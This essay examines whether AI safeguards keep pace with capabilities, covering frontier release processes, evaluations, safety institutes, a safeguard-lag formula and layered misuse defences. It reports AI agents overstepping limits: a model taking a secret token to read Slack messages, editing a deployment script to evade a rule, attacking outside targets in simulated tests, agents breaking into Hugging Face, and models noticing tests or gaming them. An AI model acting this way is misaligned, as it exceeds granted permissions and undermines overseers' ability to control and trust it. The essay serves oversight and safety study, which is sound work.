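# Keeping AI safeguards in step with AI capabilities: evaluation, institutions and secure deployment

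## How frontier AI models are released and who checks them

An AI safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Safeguards matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability so far, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write software, answer questions in science and mathematics, and increasingly work as agents, using tools and computers to carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The company that builds a frontier model normally decides when to release it. Outside specialists and state institutes test some models before release, mostly by agreement with the company, and a small body of law also applies.

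The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example of the release process. It is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" on its own scale for cyber capability, and the company published notes during the process. Most public knowledge of Astra therefore comes from the company that sells it.

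### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that the security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get at such an ability when the safeguards are on. One of Astra's safeguards is a detector that monitors the model's internal activity and can halt an answer midway while another check assesses whether the content is harmful.

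Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as by getting a model to write a working exploit. Misalignment is a system's failure to pursue what its developers and users intend, and it can occur without an attacker. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages, without explicit permission to take the token. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm. That seems right, since training a model to refuse to help criminals does little to prevent it from taking unauthorised actions while carrying out an innocent request.

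Deployment security means protecting a system in use, and everything it can reach, from attack, theft, misuse and unauthorised action. For example, a firm can use OpenAI's controls to restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications. This restriction is useful whether or not the agent is aligned.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. In another Irregular test, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, which is a measure of capability, but its average success rate, a measure of reliability, was 59%. Low reliability matters less to an attacker, who can often try again, than to a payroll department, which wants every run to be correct. Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions", a category separate from malicious use and from systemic risks such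 as effects on the labour market. It helps to separate the two here because an agent that makes random mistakes needs different remedies from one that works competently towards the wrong end.

### From training to public release

Developers first train a model on large datasets, from which it learns language and general knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. At this stage the model may already run code and use tools, so it can do damage long before any customer uses it. It can also learn to reward hack, which means finding a way to score well without achieving the task's purpose.

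In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of those agents, but the incident changed how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and wider monitoring of training runs and evaluations that involve tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

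While this was going on, the capability evaluations came back. On 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
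- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. It also held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of the model, until 28 August. On 1 September it said it now believed Astra met the threshold. So the company learned how dangerous the model was when staff were already working with it. A check at release would have come too late for part of the risk.

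Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before any public release. Even at this stage, a thief could steal the model, and the model has access to valuable systems. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies, required the model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it, and began with a period of restricted use. To estimate how Astra would behave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another AI system simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the flagged Astra runs, the model encountered a rule that allowed live deployments only from the main version of the code, and edited the deployment script to make an exception.

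A rate of 34 in 54,218 is low, but another model measured it in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI reports that the improvement remains when it excludes the runs where either model's reasoning showed this awareness. This supports the result, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

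Restricted access comes next. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, and "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Only a small group of testers had access to the most powerful cyber functions, and a tier for vetted defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Restricting access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout with Anthropic's earlier restricted release of its Mythos model.

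The danger at this stage is that the wrong people get access. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. A hijacked Daybreak Blue account would therefore be very valuable to an attacker, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. The restrictions also hinder legitimate defenders, who get almost no help with that kind of work unless they have vetted access.

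Public release exposes a model to anyone who wants to misuse it, and to ordinary users who give it access to their email, files and code. Attackers may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals, or spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking conversations. A web page may contain planted instructions that make an agent act against its user (prompt injection). OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses automated monitors to block harmful output, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts. Another monitor looks for misaligned actions and can stop an agent, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes because it runs alongside the agent.

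Some protections also got weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as better aligned and harder to jailbreak than Sol, but harder to monitor, because its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces while working) is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Calling Astra simply "safer" or "less safe" than Sol would leave out part of this result.

Developers and outside evaluators keep learning about a model after its launch. OpenAI revised Astra's system card several times in September, once to correct a misconfigured health evaluation. In December a British government institute reported that Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had done original security research of a kind it had not seen a model do on its own before. OpenAI can still adjust Astra's protections because the model runs on servers that OpenAI or its partners control. The developer of an open-weight model, which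 anyone can download, cannot do this.

### Who acts on the model

The developer has by far the largest role. It trains the model, writes the framework that sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential safeguards report, and the company's leadership then determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The public summary reasonably omits details that could help attackers, so outsiders cannot fully retrace the decision.

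Outside evaluators test models at the developer's invitation. Some are non-profits, such as SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, and METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Others are commercial, such as Irregular, and Gray Swan, which attacks models to find their weak points. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the time was short and the model's output frequently mentioned that this might be a test.

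State institutes do similar work with public money and a public mandate, and the best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in cyber security, chemistry, biology and other fields. AISI gives models question sets that are marked automatically, has agents try to break into simulated networks, and studies how much a model helps a novice. It also attacks companies' safeguards, and found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

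AISI's work on Astra shows why a separate tester is useful, because it found harmful behaviour that OpenAI's own test did not. OpenAI had built a trap in which a model could attack surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. AISI then simulated difficult cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra could not reach any real system and often considered that the setting might be fake, so AISI is unsure how well the result applies to real use.

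AISI's access to new models depends on the consent of others. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model before its launch. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get the two companies' new models at all. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the Trump administration asked developers not to share models with AISI before release, then dropped the request in October.

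The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now, both terms cover the same technology. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing assessments.

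Regulators, unlike institutes, can compel developers to cooperate. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Office, which can demand documents from developers and seek fines. The models also affect firms and public services, including those that don't use them. A hospital that has never bought an AI product still needs to fix vulnerabilities in its systems before an attacker with a capable model finds them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

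### How the arrangement arose

Very little of this existed before November 2023, when governments met for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had argued that AI companies should not be left to assess themselves, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the meeting. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. A month after the summit, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, well before any model approached the capability levels that Astra has reached.

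Cooperation between AI companies and the institutes was patchy at first. In April 2024 many companies had still not given the institutes access to their most advanced models before release, and Meta's Nick Clegg said that firms were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. At the Seoul summit in May, a group of countries and the EU agreed to form a network of institutes. During 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute replaced it with "Security", the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation.

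Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a risk management framework in 2025. They note that most risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions, including the EU through its AI Act, had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

The resulting arrangement is a looser, mostly voluntary version of the checks on medicines or aircraft: experts write a test, the product is tested before release, and the result stays informative for years. Frontier models make each of these steps harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model, unlike a medicine, may behave differently in a trial. Tests also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network named Zero Energy, its hardest test to date. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack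 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that a model solved it the first time the institute used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours.

The network had no human defenders and the models had no cyber safeguards, so the result does not prove that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine, and argues that the tools and standards for protection already exist but the urgency is new. If he is right, institutions mainly need to do familiar things much faster. But speed alone may not be enough if a test can take longer to build than it stays useful, and it is an open question whether checks built for slower technologies can work for AI.

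## What it means for safeguards to keep pace

Whether checks built for slower technologies can work for AI depends partly on what people expect of them. "Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and a company or government can do well on one while failing badly on another.

In the strictest sense, safeguards keep pace if no model reaches users until someone has shown that its protections are adequate for what it can do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies came close to this in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons and released them with additional safeguards, though adding safeguards does not quite show that they are adequate. This standard sets no deadline, because a developer can hold a model back for as long as the work takes. It also covers only releases, so it would not have protected anyone while OpenAI's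 staff were working with Astra and the company did not yet know how dangerous it was.

In a looser sense, safeguards keep pace if the safeguard lag is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some agreed length, such as three months. The safeguard lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of safeguards shown to be adequate for it. Ordinary software security works roughly this way. Vendors fix flaws after somebody finds them, and everyone tries to keep the interval short. People remain exposed in the meantime, which may be tolerable for fraud, where a bank can refund the victims, but is much less tolerable for an engineered pandemic.

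In the loosest sense, safeguards keep pace if they improve as fast as capabilities do. This doesn't limit the initial gap, so if safeguards start far behind and both double every six months, safeguards stay far behind. Safeguards and capabilities also lack a common unit of measurement. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. A fortyfold change in six months is more than five doublings, which is faster than any of the capability trends below. But AISI still got past both models' safeguards, so safeguards can improve quickly and still be inadequate.

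### The arithmetic of a lag

Let C be the capability in use and S the highest capability for which someone has shown safeguards to be adequate. Both need the same unit. A common choice is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Suppose capability doubles every d months and safeguards trail by a constant L months. Today's safeguards are then adequate for the capability of L months ago. Since that time capability has doubled L/d times, so:

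C/S = 2^(L/d)

| Lag | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (a test before release) | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Five months (building a hard new test) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Two years (passing a law) | 11 | 64 |

A six-week test is therefore a fairly minor problem at either speed, but a law that takes two years to apply is a major one. If legislators write it for models that can do an hour's work, models will be able to do 11 or 64 hours' work by the time it applies, depending on the speed. The five-month row matches the time AISI spent on its Zero Energy network.

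Halving the doubling time d squares the ratio. A ratio of 1.15 rises only to about 1.3, but a ratio of about 11 rises to roughly 116, so the slowest institutions fall behind the most when AI progress accelerates. A government that wants its safeguards to stay within a factor of two must keep its lag L to one doubling time or less, which is four months at the faster speed. The ratio can be lowered only if institutions shorten L or developers lengthen d by deliberately slowing their work.

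The formula also shows when a bounded lag differs from equal rates. While d is constant, the two are equivalent, because a fixed lag keeps C/S fixed. When d shrinks, a fixed lag lets C/S grow, so a promise to always respond within a year becomes weaker each time progress speeds up.

Two assumptions make the two-year figures look worse than they need to. The formula assumes that the law targets one level of capability, but a law that required developers to test for whatever their newest model can do would go out of date more slowly. The formula also assumes smooth growth, while capability rises in steps as new models are released.

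A horizon 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the risk, because risk depends on whether a model can complete a particular harmful task. A scam that takes ten minutes to write gets little worse when the model can work for ten hours. An intrusion that needs twenty hours of skilled work stays mostly out of reach until the horizon gets near twenty hours, and may then become practical within a single doubling, so risk could stay flat for a year and then jump. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, whether they want to do harm, whether they have the materials, and how well defenders use the same tools. An institution can use the ratio to judge how outdated its evidence is, but someone still has to work out what the newer models could do with their extra ability.

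### How fast capabilities are growing

The figures of four and seven months come from METR's work on time horizons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody could draw a long trend line before this work, because AI models quickly reach the top of each test and their scores are not comparable with those on the harder test that replaces it. METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a person a few seconds to problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours, and used the time a human expert needs as the common scale. A model's horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

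According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best models of 2023 could do tasks of a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug, and those of 2026 can do tasks of eight hours or more, such as building a complete software library. METR first estimated that the length of tasks models could do doubled every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its revised estimate of recent growth was around tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Part of that speed may be temporary, because developers have been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing quickly once it is large.

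METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear answers, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any job for a day. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test and were still useless for most purposes. Horizons are also much shorter when the work has to be reliable. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That length at least tripled, which means it doubled every seven and a half months or faster.

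AISI has its own series for cyber tasks, which uses METR's method and experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The length of task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimates a doubling time of roughly eight months and calls this an upper bound, so the true pace may have been quicker. It also acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate what models can do. The series ends with models released by October 2025, so it should not be taken as a measure of the pace in 2026, when models began to solve tests like Zero Energy.

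*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examines whether capability growth is speeding up. Researchers fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data they had left out. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Either a one-time improvement in method or a lasting change in pace can produce a result like this. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The index is measured in points, so using it in the formula above requires first deciding how many points equal a doubling.

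These measures give different rates, but they all show rapid growth. I would not trust any of them to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five. That difference matters very little for a six-week test, but it matters for a law, because over two years it separates growth by a factor of 64 from growth by a factor of 28.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Another weakness of public measures is that they mostly cover public models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look at its non-public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 11 weeks of work, from mid-August to late October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of what METR could see: test scores for internal models, records of training and computing power, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15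 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

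The estimate behind the doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot use; thezvi concedes that on released models alone one could argue for a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with no other change in the rate. An earlier safety document from Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison, and that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR's team.

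Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers have to take a good deal on trust whether or not the redactions were justified.

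In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a total above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to Scripps News, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

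The difference matters because Anthropic has a capability threshold at about that point. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capabilities, calls this "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing before its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

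Even so, METR did not treat faster progress as an emergency in itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be reached before the danger arises.

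The size of the acceleration is uncertain, which matters little for an institution that responds in weeks but a great deal for one that responds in years. If we assume for convenience that each point on the index multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount, then a speed-up by a factor k raises the ratio C/S to the power k. With an initial doubling time of seven months and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for k, the ratio would be between 1.2 and 1.5 for a six-week test, and between 22 and about 1,250 for a two-year law. The last number should not be taken literally, since few trends survive that much extrapolation.

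Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through more training compute and through better algorithms. Compute did not accelerate, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If each is equally important, in a simple model where output grows with the square root of each, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
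3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of 12x in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the agreement should carry little weight. Cotra's model is also very simple, and she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

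If she is even roughly right, the same help is available for some safeguards. AI can write tests, search for vulnerabilities and read logs. It does much less for a public consultation, a vote in parliament or a hospital that can only take its systems offline at night. So L may shrink for work that software can do and stay the same for everything else. Infobae reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in the conclusion.

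### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers worried about this long before chatbots. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, collects work on what they called the pacing problem. Marchant argues that technology is changing faster and faster, while many laws assume it will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them. He adds that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to act. In the notation above, this is the worst combination, because d is falling while L is rising.

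David Collingridge explained the difficulty with governments legislating sooner in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the effects to say which changes are needed. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so a government that acted quickly on the best available evidence would have regulated dust.

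A short lag therefore carries a risk, because a safeguard that arrives early may protect against the wrong thing and so fail to raise S. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that can be corrected later. For AI, this favours rules that produce information, such as duties to test models and report incidents, because they are useful whichever risks turn out to be serious. It also favours keeping models on a developer's servers over releasing their weights, because nobody can recall released weights.

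The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* is much the same problem applied to AI. The report itself has also struggled to keep pace with AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the report's leaders had to issue an early update before the end of that year. The title of their explanation, as listed in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, describes AI as advancing "far faster than our annual report can track".

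In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues find that capabilities have continued to improve and that companies have expanded their safety commitments. They also find that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Between now and 2030, they say, progress could plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The foreword, by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", but this is not one of the scientists' findings. The findings don't measure the safeguard lag, but they suggest that L is not falling by itself, because the test that is supposed to establish S is getting less reliable.

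### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to most of the arithmetic so far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both of these from adoption. Inventions can come quickly, but adoption is slow because organisations have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to reorganise production around it. A model that nobody uses for anything important has little effect on the world, however well it scores on tests. On this view, safeguards need to keep pace with adoption rather than invention, which leaves much more time than a four-month doubling suggests.

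For many risks, I think C, the capability in use, does grow at the speed of adoption, and institutions have some control over it. A hospital considering a diagnostic model can wait for evidence, and its regulator can insist on it. The same goes for a bank that wants to automate loans. It would be a mistake to panic about a two-year rule for medical AI just because some laboratory model has doubled its time horizon six times.

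One reply is that adoption is itself fast, but this reply is weaker than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. He doubts that this can last, because there is not enough computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as use and changes very little. Adoption is also very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

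Attackers can adopt new AI models before defenders do, because criminals and hostile states are not slowed by procurement or safety regulation. They can use a model on the day they get access, and their victims may not use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against misuse to lie mostly outside the model, for instance in defenders using AI to find and fix flaws. This may well be right, but those defences then have to work as fast as the attackers do, and Britain's cyber security agency is already telling organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

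The other very early adopters are the AI companies themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration that METR measured came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff were using these models for important work while the public was not using them at all. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running in an internal evaluation, with no customers using them. For these risks, adoption follows invention almost immediately, so safeguards timed to public adoption will arrive late.

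So the right value of d depends on the risk. For errors in medicine, lending or public services, d is the rate at which organisations hand real decisions over to AI, and ordinary regulation has a fair chance of keeping up. For cyberattacks and for what happens inside AI companies, d is close to the rate at which the models themselves improve.

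## Safeguards against misuse and how their strength is measured

For misuse, S depends on how hard it is to get harmful help out of a model. This matters in biology, for example, where AISI found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. A feasible protocol is still a long way from a weapon, but companies now have stronger safeguards for biology than for most other subjects.

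### The layers between a user and harmful help

When someone asks a model on a developer's servers to help make a weapon, the first obstacle is the model's training. Developers reward the model for refusing such requests, then attack it themselves and train it to resist the attacks that worked. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) find that these methods improved during the year, but that attackers still routinely devise new attacks that succeed.

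Classifiers are separate AI systems that check what the user types and what the model writes. Anthropic trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless questions. That amounts to 3.8 million wrongly refused requests in every billion, so developers have good reason to limit classifiers to a few subjects. Anthropic says its second version is more robust and refuses far fewer harmless questions.

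Companies monitor accounts for patterns across many requests. A person can divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, and a check on single messages will probably miss this. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) notes that most research on defences that analyse sequences of requests was on computer vision, and that work on language models was recent. Even with monitoring, a user may receive useful answers before the company closes the account.

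Identity checks assess the person instead of the request. They let a developer give vetted security researchers help that it refuses to everyone else, but they concentrate the risk in a few accounts, such as those with access to Astra's Daybreak Blue tier.

Finally, a developer has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers without any classifiers, monitoring or identity checks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's security must now guard against insiders, and that the company recommends the whole industry guard against them too, including chief executives. The recommendation refers to the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

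### When layers multiply

Bengio and colleagues compare this strategy, known as defence in depth, to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard with holes in it, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up.

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get through. But if one technique gets past all three, the layers may all miss the same 10%, and the second and third add nothing. In general, the share that gets through is:

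P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the share of all attacks that the first layer misses, p₂ is the share of those that the second layer also misses, and p₃ is the share of attacks missed by both that the third also misses. Developers can't measure p₂ or p₃ by testing each layer separately, so they have to test the layers together.

Even a small overlap in the attacks that the layers miss makes the combined defense much weaker. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of attacks overall, one attack in a hundred defeats all three at once, and the failures are otherwise independent. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, almost eleven times as many as with full independence.

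Refusal training and a classifier that reads text both work from the words of a request, so the same disguise may fool both. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding monitors that read the model's internal activity. These can be harder to bypass than text filters because they depend on how the model has understood the request.

The percentages are also calculated as if attacks arrived at random, but a real attacker tries again and keeps whatever works. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a whole category of harmful requests, can reuse it. Anthropic's first classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but participants in its bounty programme still found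 one universal jailbreak. Monitoring accounts helps because a thousand failed attempts are fairly easy to notice.

### What refusal rates miss

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to calculate, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones on the same subjects, and gives refusals more weight. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up against common attacks. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

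Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. One problem with such tests is that a refusal can be the wrong answer. A person with suicidal thoughts needs sympathy and directions to human help, so a model that declines every question about suicide can score well on a safety test while failing the people who most need a good response. This argument is correct, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it because customers dislike refusals.

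The post also criticises single-prompt tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that people often work up to a harmful request in small steps, so a good answer to the first message does not guarantee a good answer to the fifth. Business Standard describes one of the post's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

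Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, which makes the test much harder to pass. A model that handles each message correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 90% of five-message conversations but only 67% of twenty-message ones. If the user is escalating, the later messages are probably also harder to handle than the first.

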